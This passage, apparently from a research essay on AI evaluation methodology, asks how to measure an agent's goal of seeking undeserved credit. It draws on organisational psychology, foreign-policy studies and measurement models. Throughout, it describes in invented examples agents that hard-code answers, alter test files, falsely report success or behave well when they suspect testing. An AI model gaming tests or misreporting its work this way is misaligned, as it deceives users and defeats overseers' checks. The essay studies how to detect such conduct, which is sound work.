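Employees who dislike their jobs can come in late, stay home, do as little as possible or quit. Kathy Hanisch and Charles Hulin sorted such behaviors into work withdrawal, which covers temporary escapes like lateness and absence, and job withdrawal, which covers leaving for good by quitting or retiring. They added up the behaviors within each group and studied the totals.

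According to Rosse and Miller's *Toward a Comprehensive Model of the Employee Adaptation Decision Process* (2000), Gary Blau objected in 1998 that two categories lumped together too much, such as excused and unexcused absences. Blau also argued that studies had not consistently linked job satisfaction to the totals. Where they did find a link, it was modest and rarely stronger than the link with the best single behavior.

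Hanisch, Hulin and Roznowski (1998), in *The importance of individuals' repertoires of behaviors*, replied that general withdrawal constructs are more useful than single behaviors because findings about them are more likely to carry over to other situations, populations and times. Rosse and Miller agree and add that, in practice, an employer that treats one behavior may just get another in its place. They imagine a programmer who wants to quit a boring job but stays for a large bonus, then starts taking the occasional day off because the work is still boring. They call this symptom substitution, but the hypothetical example only illustrates the idea and doesn't test it.

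In most of the data, people who are often late are also absent more and quit more, whereas they should do both less if substitution were the main force. In *A Note on the Structure of Employee Withdrawal*, Beehr and Gupta (1978) saw reasons to expect either positive or negative relationships among lateness, absence, quitting and psychological withdrawal. They found low to moderate positive correlations in a study of 651 employees of five organizations in the American Midwest. *Correlates of employee lateness*, a meta-analysis of 30 samples by Koslowsky, Sagie and colleagues, estimated a corrected correlation of 0.40 between lateness and absence and 0.27 between lateness and quitting.

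Koslowsky and colleagues consider these figures consistent with a progression in which unhappy employees first come in late, then miss days and finally quit. On that view, a mild behavior leads to a stronger one instead of substituting for it. Harrison, Newman and Roth (2006) combined lateness, absence and quitting with measures of job performance, and found that a model with one general behavioral construct fit better than models that kept the behaviors separate. Overall job attitude correlated with that construct at 0.59. These results support Hanisch and her coauthors against Blau on the value of aggregates, but they make substitution look less important, at least when researchers compare different employees.

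Rosse and Miller nevertheless consider negative correlations reasonable within individual employees, since one successful response to dissatisfaction should make others unnecessary. Two behaviors can correlate negatively within each employee but positively across employees. Suppose half of a company's employees are each late on 10% of days and absent on another 10%, while the other half are late on 2% and absent on another 2%. Nobody can be both late and absent on the same day. For an employee in the first group, lateness and absence on a given day correlate at −0.11. But over a year of 250 working days, if each day is independent of the others, the employees' totals correlate at about +0.87, because the first group is both late and absent much more often.

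The negative figure in this invented example isn't evidence of substitution either. It arises only because an absent employee can't arrive late, and it would be the same if the employee missed the bus on some days and had the flu on others. Rosse and Miller mention both this physical limit and the statistical problem with rare behaviors. If 5% of employees quit and 40% are sometimes late, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.28, even if every employee who quits has also been late. A weak correlation may therefore reflect how rarely people quit rather than what they want.

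Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, come closer to a real test. They sort responses to a bad job into leaving (exit), trying to improve things (voice), waiting patiently (loyalty) and letting one's work slide (neglect). They cite an earlier factor analysis in which loyalty and exit loaded with opposite signs on one factor, as did voice and neglect on another. This resembles the two-route example, where hard-coding and altering tests were at opposite ends of a single factor. But satisfaction could explain the result more simply, because people who had liked their jobs before the trouble started were more inclined to voice and loyalty and less inclined to exit and neglect.

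In their first study, 128 students read about an employee whose supervisor had started giving arbitrary instructions. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of eight versions of the story, which varied the employee's earlier job satisfaction, investment in the job and quality of alternatives. They also surveyed employees and ran a laboratory experiment. Over the three studies, better alternatives encouraged exit and discouraged loyalty, which is consistent with leaving and waiting patiently being substitutes. Better alternatives also encouraged voice, so leaving and speaking up didn't behave like substitutes. The researchers suggest this may be because a worker with another offer has more power to demand changes. If so, an offer changes more than the appeal of leaving, which also makes it harder to read the loyalty result as evidence of substitution.

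### Governments with several policies

In 1984, Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr raised the same issue for the study of foreign policy. Governments can respond to one problem with different policies. A government that feels threatened, for example, might build up its army or find an ally. A study that looks at only one policy may therefore wrongly conclude that the problem had no effect.

*A Model of Foreign Policy Substitutability* (Morgan and Palmer, 2000) derives two predictions that help explain why correlations between policies are hard to interpret. If a state becomes more capable relative to others, it should put more resources into all its foreign policies. If one policy becomes more efficient, the state should put less into the others, which is substitution. The first effect can hide the second, just as differences in how much food animals acquire can hide their trade-offs.

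*Substitution Is in the Variance* (Clark, Nordstrom and Reed, 2008) looks for substitution in how much states' choices vary. The paper argues that poor states can afford few policies, so they tend to choose cheap ones, while rich states have more discretion, so their behavior varies more. Suppose three policies cost 1, 2 and 3 units. If poor states can afford only the first, the variance in the cost of their choices is zero. If rich states are split equally among all three, the variance is 2/3. An analyst who compared only the averages would see that rich states spend more but miss that they have more options.

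Rich states' higher variance may come from having more goals rather than from choosing among routes to the same goal. In *Give or Take*, Palmer, Wohlander and Morgan (2002) assume that every state has two goals, to change the parts of the status quo it dislikes and to preserve the parts it likes. If a government cuts its army and spends the money on foreign aid, its budget would look the same whether it had found a cheaper way to get what it already wanted or had come to care more about change than about preservation.

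*Foreign policy substitutability and internal economic problems in enduring rivalries* (2000) examines two seemingly contradictory responses to economic trouble at home. A government might start a dispute with an old rival, perhaps to distract the public, or it might settle the rivalry to save money. The paper jointly estimates how economic conditions affect the chances of each outcome, which is sensible because studying one policy alone could hide an effect. But it relies on historical records, and some governments may always escalate while others always settle, with no government ever replacing one policy with the other.

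### Blocking one problem behavior

The best evidence of substitution comes from applied behavior analysis, a field that treats problem behavior by changing its consequences. Behavior analysts group behaviors into a functional response class when the same consequence maintains them. For example, a student may get a teacher's attention by raising a hand or by kicking a classmate. The two acts look nothing alike, but they belong to the same class if attention maintains both.

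*The Effects of Fixed-Time Reinforcement Schedules on Functional Response Classes* (Heinicke, 2011) describes several experiments on such classes. Sprague and Horner (1992) worked with two adolescents with severe intellectual disabilities, each of whom had several problem behaviors. When just one behavior was blocked or reprimanded, at least one of the others increased. All the problem behaviors decreased when the treatment addressed the whole class by rewarding an alternative behavior and helping the adolescents during teaching. Shukla and Albin (1996) studied an adolescent whose behavior got him out of assigned tasks. Once milder acts like pushing away the materials no longer earned him a break, he hit himself and kicked other people more.

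These studies had only one or two participants, but the researchers changed a behavior's consequences and saw other behaviors increase in response, which no survey of coping or lateness had done. Interpreting the results as substitution also requires knowing that the behaviors serve the same function. Rapp and colleagues (2004) restricted the most frequent repetitive movement of several children and adolescents with developmental disabilities. Another movement increased in some of them and decreased in others. Heinicke points out that Rapp and colleagues never tested what maintained each movement. One might have provided a feeling and another a sound, in which case the movements had no shared function.

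Taking away a reward could also provoke new behavior directly. Lubinski and Thompson describe how rats fed on certain schedules drink excessively, and how such schedules can also lead to aggression, eating things that aren't food, or running in a wheel. The strength of these behaviors depends on the time between feedings. Several behaviors can therefore share a cause and compete for the animal's time without being different ways of getting the food. If a treatment changes when rewards arrive, some of the new behavior may arise this way.

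People may also react to the restriction itself. Schumpe and Leander discuss psychological reactance, in which a choice becomes more attractive because somebody has taken it away. They explain it as goal-directed behavior driven by needs related to autonomy. A patient who kicks more after staff block another behavior might be protesting against them and no longer trying to get a break. That wouldn't count as substitution, which requires the goal to stay the same.

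Shabani, Carr and Petursdottir (2009) avoided much of this uncertainty by creating a response class from scratch. They gave children three buttons that took different amounts of effort to press and taught them that each could earn food or tokens. When all three buttons earned rewards, three of the four children mostly pressed the easiest. When the easiest button stopped earning them, most presses moved to the medium button, and the children returned to the easiest once it earned rewards again. The researchers knew that the buttons served the same function because they had set the rewards themselves. If the children had switched out of general frustration, they would more likely have pressed both remaining buttons instead of favoring the easier one.

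Effort doesn't always determine the order in which people try behaviors. *Development of an Analogue of a Response-Class Hierarchy* (Shabani, 2005), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, found a clear order in only three of five participants. *Parameters of reinforcement and response‐class hierarchies* varied the rewards instead of the effort, with eight people who had intellectual disabilities. Differences in reward quality produced an order in all five people tested, differences in how often the reward came in three of six, and differences in delay in only two of eight. So even when two behaviors are substitutes, it may be hard to predict which one a person will try next.

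Correlations would hide substitution in many response classes. The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes milder and more severe problem behaviors in a class as tending to occur together, with the milder ones more common unless something restricts them. They probably rise and fall together because a person who badly wants attention or a break tries several ways of getting it. Only an intervention would show that the severe behavior can replace the mild one.

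In a laboratory task with four participants, Heinicke delivered the reward at fixed times whatever the participant did, instead of making one response harder. The procedure targeted only one response, but in general all the responses in the class became less frequent. A shared goal explains this well, since a person who is already getting the reward doesn't need any of the responses that earn it. By contrast, a person who has one behavior blocked still wants the reward and has fewer ways to get it.

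The review suggests, though, that free rewards in clinical use might encourage milder problem behaviors from the same class, which could replace the severe ones. Many studies don't measure the milder behaviors, so a researcher could record a drop in the whole class when the patient had only switched to the milder ones.

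## Causal indicators and composites

An evaluator who expects behaviors to replace one another can measure all of them and combine the scores. In the example with 120 systems, a plain sum identified every agent with the goal, even though alpha was −1. It therefore makes sense to consider the two measurement models that don't require the indicators to correlate. In one, the indicators cause a hidden variable that also has other causes. In the other, they make up a score.

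Researchers often call both models formative, which has caused much confusion. According to Bollen and Bauldry, the sociologist H. M. Blalock was apparently the first, in 1964, to separate indicators that cause a variable from indicators that are its effects. Fornell and Bookstein defined formative indicators in 1982 as the parts of an exact combination, but later researchers also used the word for Blalock's causal indicators.

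### The two equations

Causal indicators are causes of a hidden variable η. With all variables measured from their averages,

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

or η = γ'x + ζ for short. Each x is an indicator, and its coefficient γ (gamma) is the expected change in η when that indicator goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The disturbance ζ (zeta) stands for every other cause of η. For example, if divorce and a change of job are the indicators of exposure to stress, a burglary that nobody asked about belongs in ζ. The model assumes that ζ is uncorrelated with the indicators.

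The disturbance ζ is part of η, unlike measurement error ε in a reflective model, which distorts one score without changing η. The burglary victim, for example, really has had more exposure to stress. A large ζ means that the list of causes is incomplete, and ζ can be large even if every answer on the questionnaire is accurate.

A composite has no disturbance:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

or C = w'x. A student's grade average is a familiar example. Given the marks and their weights, nothing else can change the average. A researcher can set the weights w in advance or have a program choose the ones that best predict some outcome.

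Bollen and Bauldry describe a researcher who combines age, sex and race into a composite to compare their joint effect with the effect of education. These variables have little in common, and the researcher could have added education to the composite too. Causal indicators, by contrast, must all fit the definition of one concept, and their coefficients should stay the same whichever consequence of that concept the researcher studies.

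### Correlations and omitted indicators

Neither equation explains why the indicators have the values they do. For two causal indicators, the variance of the hidden variable is

Var(η) = γ₁²Var(x₁) + γ₂²Var(x₂) + 2γ₁γ₂Cov(x₁, x₂) + Var(ζ)

A composite's variance has the same form without the last term. In both models the covariance between the indicators is an input, whereas in the one-factor model it equals λ₁λ₂Var(η). So these two models allow any pattern of signs among the correlations, while the one-factor model rules some out. Correlations of −0.2, 0 and 0.9 are equally acceptable, and neither the sign rule nor the tetrad test applies.

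Bollen and Lennox made many researchers aware in 1991 that causal indicators of the same variable need not correlate positively. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of social interaction, with time spent with friends, family, coworkers and strangers as the indicators. Someone who spends Saturday with family can't spend it with friends, so these two indicators may well correlate negatively, even though both add to the person's total social interaction.

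This freedom is easy to abuse. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, complains that some researchers find low internal consistency and conclude that their measures must be formative, when they may just have written bad reflective ones. Bollen and Bauldry, who defend causal indicators, agree that low or negative correlations can have either explanation, so an alpha of −1 doesn't show that a battery is formative.

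Unlike good reflective indicators, formative ones are not interchangeable. *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008) quotes Bollen and Lennox's warning that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". For example, without the question about coworkers, a person who socializes only at work looks isolated.

Omitting an indicator changes a composite by definition, since a sum of three things is a different score from a sum of four. With causal indicators, the omitted cause becomes part of the disturbance term ζ. If that cause correlates with the remaining indicators, it violates the assumption that ζ is uncorrelated with them, and their coefficients become biased. Substitutable behaviors make such a correlation likely, because a system that uses an unmeasured route has less need of the measured ones.

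Suppose 20 agents that use an unmeasured fourth route join the 120 in the earlier example. Let η be 1 for the 80 agents that seek undeserved credit and 0 for the other 60. With all four routes in the equation, each would have a coefficient of 1. But the 60 agents with an η of 0 and the 20 that use the fourth route show none of the three measured behaviors, and the average η of these 80 agents is 0.25. With only the measured routes in the equation, the coefficient of each is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which understates its effect.

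### Why causal indicators need measured effects

That calculation treated η as known, but in practice the evaluator observes only the indicators, and their correlations contain no information about η. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom point out in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (2015) that the same causal indicators could combine in infinitely many ways to produce infinitely many hidden variables. The model is not identified, meaning that the data don't determine unique values for its coefficients, and adding causal indicators doesn't fix this.

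One measured effect of η helps a little. Let y₁ = η + ε₁, where the loading of 1 gives η the same unit as y₁. Substituting the equation for η gives

y₁ = γ'x + (ζ + ε₁)

This is an ordinary regression, so the evaluator can estimate every γ. But ζ and ε₁ appear only as a sum. If the indicators explain a fifth of the variance in y₁, the rest could be variation in η or noise in y₁.

A second effect, y₂ = λη + ε₂, solves this problem. Its regression is

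y₂ = λγ'x + (λζ + ε₂)

Each coefficient in this regression is λ times the matching coefficient in the first, so their ratio is λ. If ε₁ and ε₂ are unrelated, the residuals of the two regressions share only ζ. Their covariance is then λVar(ζ), and dividing it by λ gives the variance of the disturbance. A model that includes both causes and effects of one hidden variable is called a multiple-indicator, multiple-cause (MIMIC) model.

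The model is also testable. With three causes and two effects, the regressions produce six coefficients, which the model has to reproduce from three γs and one λ. This imposes two restrictions, which together mean that the ratio between the coefficients for the two effects must be the same for every cause. Franke and colleagues call this the proportionality constraint.

### The perceived-health survey

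Bollen and Bauldry fit these models to answers from 483 American adults in the 1991 General Social Survey. The hidden variable is how healthy people think they are. The three causal indicators are an illness in the past year bad enough to see a doctor, a hospital stay or disability in the past year, and one in the four years before that. The two effects are people's ratings of their own health and their satisfaction with it. If people came to feel less healthy, both ratings should fall, but they would not necessarily go to hospital.

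The ratings correlate at 0.56, as two effects of one variable should. The causes have no such pattern. Seeing a doctor correlates at 0.34 with a recent hospital stay or disability and at 0.01 with an earlier one. The recent and earlier ones correlate at −0.23, which is about as low as possible given that 18% of people reported a recent one and 20% an earlier one. Almost nobody can have been counted under both, probably because of how the survey recorded the answers.

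A one-factor model of all five indicators fits badly. Chi-square measures misfit and should be close to the number of restrictions if the model is right, but here it is 61.4 with five restrictions. The MIMIC model has a chi-square of 1.66 with two restrictions. The table gives the MIMIC estimates next to the coefficients from a separate regression for each rating. Bollen and Bauldry report those coefficients as the weights of two composites.

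| Cause | Effect on self-rated health | Effect on satisfaction | Ratio | MIMIC estimate (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill enough to see a doctor | −0.24 | −0.56 | 2.3 | −0.28 |
| Hospital or disability, past year | −0.50 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.45 |
| Hospital or disability, earlier four years | −0.10 | −0.26 | 2.6 | −0.13 |

A recent hospital stay or disability lowers perceived health by 0.45 points on the self-rating scale. The estimate for the earlier period is not clearly different from zero. The MIMIC model replaces the three ratios with a single λ of 1.82, and the low chi-square means that chance could easily explain the differences between the ratios. When Bollen and Bauldry added age, sex and race, the chi-square rose to 25.2 with six restrictions, so the larger model is probably too simple. They suggest that some of these characteristics may directly affect one of the ratings.

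The three causes explain only 19% of the variance in perceived health, and the disturbance, ζ, accounts for the other 81%. A composite failed here because it has no disturbance. Under a composite model, the two ratings should be uncorrelated once the three causes are accounted for, but they remain strongly correlated. The chi-square was 140 with one restriction.

Bollen and Bauldry also tried a simple sum of the three causes. They gave it the same variance as the hidden variable, fixed its effect on self-rated health at 1, and estimated its effect on satisfaction as 0.86, against 1.82 in the MIMIC model. They use this result to warn against replacing a hidden variable with an index, but their published covariances allow a milder reading. Without the fixed value, the sum's effect on self-rated health would be about 0.45. Its effect on satisfaction would then be 1.9 times its effect on self-rated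 health, close to the ratio in the MIMIC model. The sum falls short because it captures little of perceived health, which three questions about illness are too few to measure.

### Edwards against Bollen

Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable in the 2000 paper with Bagozzi, but later urged researchers to abandon it. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) responds to seven common criticisms. It argues that the critics mostly confuse causal indicators with composites, use circular reasoning, or blame causal indicators for problems that all indicators have.

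One of Edwards's objections is that the resulting variable has no clear meaning. Survey designers avoid asking a manager for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody could tell what a middling rating meant. Edwards argues that adding up three separate ratings, or making them causes of one variable, creates the same ambiguity. Bollen and Bauldry answer that causal indicators should all belong to one dimension of a concept, and that a concept with several dimensions needs a hidden variable for each.

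For substitutable behaviors, the ambiguity of a summed score may not matter. In the 120-system example, a sum of 1 could mean that an agent hard-coded answers or that it altered the tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent seeks undeserved credit doesn't need to know which, though an engineer trying to close the loophole would.

Edwards also objects that formative models treat their indicators as free of error. A person's reported income, for instance, is not exactly what the person earned. Test scores for AI systems also contain error. If an agent hard-codes in 10% of runs, an evaluator who watches 20 runs has about a 12% chance of never seeing it do so. Kruasom warns that a composite can be an exact function of its components and still inherit their errors.

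The two sides nearly agree on this point. Edwards proposes that the true quantities, such as actual income, should cause η, with each reported score as a reflective indicator of one of them. Bollen and Bauldry propose essentially the same model for cases where measurement error is too large to ignore. They add that it usually requires two or more indicators of each true quantity, so the remedy takes a lot of extra measurement.

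The longest argument is about the measured effects that an unidentified model needs. Edwards argues that choosing different effects can change the model's coefficients, and therefore what the hidden variable means. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, see this as a particular concern for formative models. They call it "interpretational confounding", which Burt defined in 1976 as a difference between what a hidden variable means in the data and the meaning the researcher gave it beforehand.

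Franke and colleagues illustrate the problem with drinking. If the outcomes are signs of intoxication, the amounts of beer, wine and spirits a person drinks are indicators of alcohol consumption. If the outcome is feeling full, the same three amounts are indicators of calories or liquid. They also analyzed 331 films, using the power of the star, director and producer as causes of "personnel attractiveness":

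- With the number of cinema screens in the first two weeks as outcomes, the star mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.20 against 0.12 for the director.
- With reviews and viewer ratings as outcomes, only the director had a significant effect.
- With short-term and long-term box office as outcomes, all three had significant effects, and the director's was the largest at 0.20.

Researchers who replied accept that coefficients can change like this but attribute the change to a misspecified model. In *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator* (2007), Bollen argues that the coefficients of true causal indicators should vary only by chance and with the unit chosen for η. Any larger change is a sign that the model is wrong, perhaps because the indicators affect an outcome directly. Bainter and Bollen (2014), in *Interpretational Confounding or Confounded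 Interpretations of Causal Indicators?*, tested this with simulated data, where they knew the true model. When they specified the effects correctly, the confounding did not appear. Rhemtulla and colleagues, who are critics, accept that result.

Bollen's side is right about the cause, but that helps researchers only if they can detect the misspecification. In the film data, a researcher with a single pair of closely related outcomes would not have detected it. Each of the three models listed above fit well on its own, and the paired outcomes in each correlated at 0.83 or more. Franke and colleagues explain that if two outcomes are alternative measures of one thing, almost any cause will affect them in the same proportion, so the proportionality constraint tests nothing. The constraint failed for videotape and DVD rentals, which correlated at 0.56, and a model with all eight outcomes fit very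 poorly.

The same doubt applies to the health survey. Asking people to rate their health and asking how satisfied they are with it is nearly asking the same question twice. The good fit is evidence that the ratings share a hidden variable, but weak evidence that illness and hospital stays are part of that variable's definition rather than just some of its causes.

Rhemtulla and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the simulation. They argue that if the effects are right, the causal indicators contribute nothing to the measurement, because the effects alone determine what the hidden variable is. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors rejected formative measurement by then, and Bollen and Diamantopoulos were among the few exceptions. Many of the objections to formative measurement don't apply to a composite with fixed weights,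 because using one doesn't require claiming that a hidden variable exists.

### Scoring the three routes

Rhemtulla and colleagues note that interpretational confounding can't occur with a fixed rule, because no outcome influences the weights. The evaluator still has to choose the rule. To combine hard-coding, altering the test file and falsely reporting success, the evaluator could, for example, add up the number of runs with each behavior, take the largest of the three numbers, or count the runs with at least one of the behaviors. Only the first is strictly a composite, since the others aren't weighted sums.

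These rules agree when each system sticks to one route. They come apart when a system uses several, as in this invented example with 100 runs per system:

| System | Runs with each behavior | Sum | Maximum | Any route used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one route only | 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uses all three, one per run | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Uses all three together in 20 runs | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
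| Uses all three together in 60 runs | 60, 60, 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |

The maximum understates the second system, which seeks undeserved credit as often as the first but gets a third of the score because it varies its methods. The sum overstates the third system, giving it the same score as the first, although the third behaved honestly in 80 runs and the first in only 40. Counting the runs in which a system used at least one route avoids both errors, but the evaluator needs a record of each run. The second and third systems have identical totals for every behavior, so a table of totals can't distinguish them.

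One argument for the sum is that a system that hard-codes, alters the tests and lies in a single run may have a stronger goal of getting the credit than one that stops after the first of these. But the behaviors may be complements on that task, as cheating and misleading reports sometimes were in Ozer and Nti's experiment. A sum would score an episode with both as 2 and an episode with only cheating as 1. The extra point would be for hiding the cheating, which matters but isn't a second attempt to get credit.

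The any-route rule is prone to false alarms. Suppose an agent that isn't seeking undeserved credit still triggers each test by accident in 5% of runs. If the accidents are independent, it triggers at least one of three tests in 14% of runs, and at least one of ten tests in 40%. An evaluator who adds routes to avoid missing anything will therefore wrongly accuse more agents that are merely careless. With a sum, the evaluator can at least see that most of these agents triggered only one test.

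The any-route count seems the best of the three for measuring how often a system seeks undeserved credit, provided that each test has a low false-alarm rate. The evaluator should report the separate rates next to it. Edwards similarly recommends dropping a combined variable that is nothing more than its parts and studying the parts jointly. Whichever rule the evaluator uses, the score describes behavior in the tested settings, and treating it as a measure of the goal requires further evidence.

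### What two measured effects would add

A MIMIC model could supply some of that evidence if the evaluator had two measured effects of the goal. Consequences of cheating, such as how many tasks a system passes and how highly users rate its work, would be a poor choice. Hard-coding and altering the test file raise the number of tasks passed, while a false report can raise only the ratings. The model would rightly fail because different ways of cheating would affect the two outcomes in different proportions.

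Effects of the goal itself would be better. For example, an evaluator could tell an agent that it will get full credit whatever it submits, and measure how much less work it does. An agent that wants working code should keep working, while one that wants only credit has no reason to. In separate runs, the evaluator could let the agent choose between two similar tasks, one with strict grading and one with lax, and record how often it picks the lax one. Neither measure counts hard-coding, tampering or false reports, so neither duplicates the measures of those routes.

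The two measures would also have to be unrelated apart from the goal, which is harder to arrange. A system that suspects it is being tested might behave well in both. One that tries to save effort might stop working early and pick the lax task without caring about credit. The unexplained parts of the two measures would then correlate for a reason unrelated to the goal, and that correlation would become part of ζ in the model.

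If the reflective measures were sound, they would provide most of the information about the construct, as Rhemtulla and colleagues say. In the health survey, the MIMIC estimates imply that perceived health accounts for 53% of the variance in one rating and 59% in the other. The best estimate of a person's perceived health from the two ratings alone would capture about 72% of its variance. Adding the three causal indicators would raise this to about 74%, while those indicators alone would capture 19%.

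The causal indicators are still needed to identify the model in that survey, however. Two effects have only one covariance between them, which can't determine both λ and the variance of η. The regressions on the causes supply the missing information. With three or more valid effects, the model would be identified without any causes.

The balance could be quite different for the three routes. Suppose the evaluator adds two noisy effects of the goal to the data on the 120 agents. Each route would get a coefficient of 1, and the disturbance would have zero variance. The noisy effects would establish what the sum of the routes measures, but the sum would be a more accurate score for any single agent than the effects.

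If the data also included the 20 agents with the unmeasured fourth route, the coefficients would drop to 0.75 and the disturbance would make up 44% of the variance in η. That would be a useful warning that the battery is missing something.

The model would fit the original 120 agents perfectly even though its equation treats the routes as causes of the goal, when in the example the goal led the agents to use the routes.

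## Whether behaviors can form a goal

A formative model can fit the routes perfectly and still be the wrong model of the goal. Many people would nevertheless find the following argument for one convincing:

1. Behaviors that serve the same goal can replace one another, so they need not correlate positively.
2. Formative models allow any pattern of correlations between indicators.
3. Therefore, behaviors that replace one another are formative indicators of the goal.

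Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It would follow only if no other kind of model allowed low or negative correlations. In the example with 120 systems, the goal caused all three behaviors and every pair still correlated at −0.2.

### What a low correlation is evidence for

Observing one particular pattern gives little support to a model that allows every pattern. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four explanations: a one-factor model, a causal-indicator model, a single goal whose routes compete, and three unrelated behaviors. All three correlations between the behaviors then turn out negative. Ignoring sampling error, this can't happen under the one-factor model. Suppose it has a probability of 1/2 if the routes compete. The other two explanations don't favor any particular signs, so assume a probability of 1/8 under each, the same as for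 three tails in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a single goal with competing routes rises to 2/3, while the probability of the causal-indicator model falls to 1/6.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument fails. The negative correlations rule out the one-factor model, but they mainly support the explanation that predicted them. The evaluator could add a reason for the negative signs to the causal-indicator model, such as a limit on turns, but that limit would explain the signs just as well if the goal caused the behaviors.

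Edwards holds that low internal consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for calling measures formative, and that it has no bearing on the choice between formative and reflective measures. He is right that it can't show the direction of causation, but it can still be evidence against a one-factor model.

Low correlations between behaviors could also mean that several goals lie behind them. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that data will often violate both reflective and formative models, because several variables generally matter causally rather than one. For example, an agent that hard-codes to pass the tests and an agent that reports success to please the user may not share a goal.

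High correlations can mislead researchers too. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* (MacCoun, 2013) discusses a diagnosis that requires at least two of 11 criteria, such as craving, withdrawal and neglected obligations. Analysts routinely report that the criteria measure a single dimension, although experts debate for years which distinct problems to include. MacCoun suspects that the result is spurious. When registered heroin users in European trials got easy access to the drug, their crime fell and their health improved, but many took larger daily doses. If the treatment had reduced a single underlying severity, all of these problems should have improved together.

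### Four criteria applied to the three routes

Correlations can't show which model is correct, so researchers need other grounds for choosing one. In *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*, Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) found that few marketing studies used formative models, even where they should have, and developed conceptual criteria for the choice. The criteria are the direction of causation between the construct and its indicators, whether the indicators are interchangeable, whether they covary, and whether they share causes and effects.

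Causation seems to run from the goal to the behaviors. Edwards and Bagozzi suggest checking the direction by changing the construct and then measuring it. For example, researchers can give people a switch that stops an electric shock, which increases their sense of control, and then ask how much control they feel. An evaluator could train an agent to care whether its code works and then rerun the battery. Hard-coding, altered tests and false reports should all become rarer. This test assumes that the training changed the goal and not just the three behaviors. In the other direction, locking the test file stops an agent from altering it but gives the agent no reason to want credit less.

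The interchangeability criterion gives a less clear answer. In the 120-system example, without the test for hard-coding, the remaining tests would miss 20 of the 60 agents with the goal, which is much worse than the loss of precision expected from dropping a reflective indicator. But "seeking undeserved credit" would still mean the same thing, whereas dropping a formative indicator would change the meaning.

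Covariation counts against a reflective reading but, for the reasons above, doesn't positively support a formative one.

Reflective indicators should also have the same causes and effects. The three routes share the goal as a cause, but each also depends on its own circumstances. File permissions affect how easily an agent can alter the tests, and a reviewer who never checks the work makes false reports more attractive. The effects also differ, since an altered test file can hide bugs from everyone who later runs the tests, while a hard-coded answer spoils only the agent's own solution.

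Choosing a model by counting the criteria that favor it would be a mistake, and would probably lead an evaluator to a formative one. Interchangeability and covariation both fail because an agent that uses one route has less need of another, so counting both would count one fact twice. More importantly, a causal-indicator equation represents the behaviors as causing the goal. If the goal causes the behaviors, the equation is wrong whatever the correlations are.

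Wrongly treating behaviors as causes of the goal leads to strange conclusions. Suppose a developer moves an agent that often alters test files into an environment where all three routes are closed. Its score on every behavior drops to zero, and so does its value on the goal if each route has a coefficient of 1 and the goal has no other causes. If the developer reopens a route and the agent cheats again, the equation implies that the agent lost its goal and then regained it. It is much more plausible that the agent had the goal all along.

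An evaluator can still add up the behaviors. Psychologists routinely add up answers that they regard as effects of a trait, and doing so doesn't make the answers causes of the trait.

### Disposition, activity and harm

People often use one name for several things they might want to measure. Kruasom gives the example of "resilience", which can mean a hidden disposition, a set of resources, a constructed index or a property of a whole system. Jarvis, in *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, therefore advises researchers to work out exactly what they plan to measure before writing a questionnaire. An evaluator studying credit-seeking might want to know how strongly a system is disposed to seek undeserved credit, how often it does so, or how much harm results.

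These can differ greatly, as four invented systems show. Suppose it takes one hour to repair a hard-coded solution, five hours to repair an altered test file and two hours to deal with a false report.

| System | Runs out of 100 in which it would seek undeserved credit if every route were open | Runs in which it did so | Hours of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes answers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alters test files | 20 | 20 | 100 |
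| Wants credit but has no open route | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes careless false reports | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The system with no available route has the strongest disposition but does no damage. The system that alters test files seeks credit half as often as the one that hard-codes, but causes two and a half times as much repair work.

A composite is well suited to measuring harm. The total repair time is by definition the sum of the repair times for each act, so nobody has to assume that a hidden variable causes it. Careless false reports count in full because they mislead a user just as much as deliberate ones. A harm score is like the economic index that van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast with a thermometer in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. Temperature causes the thermometer's reading, while the index only summarizes an economy and doesn't cause companies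 to succeed.

MacCoun calls formative models "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or some other authority decides what counts. That is a weakness if the aim is to discover whether an agent has a goal, but it is acceptable for measuring harm, because somebody has to decide how bad a corrupted test file is compared with a false report, and that decision partly depends on what people value.

Total activity is also a whole made up of parts. Edwards points out that the relation between a whole and its parts isn't causal, since a cause must be distinct from its effect, so a composite is appropriate and a causal-indicator model isn't. But the evaluator has to know which acts served the goal. A plain count would record 20 acts of credit-seeking for the careless system, although none of its false reports had that purpose.

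The disposition is harder to capture because it includes what a system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. The system with no open route scores zero on any weighted sum of its behaviors, whatever the weights. A composite can still be excellent evidence of a disposition, as the plain sum was for the 120 agents, but only if the evaluator gives each system a chance to use the routes it favors and few systems show the behaviors for other reasons.

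### The realist view

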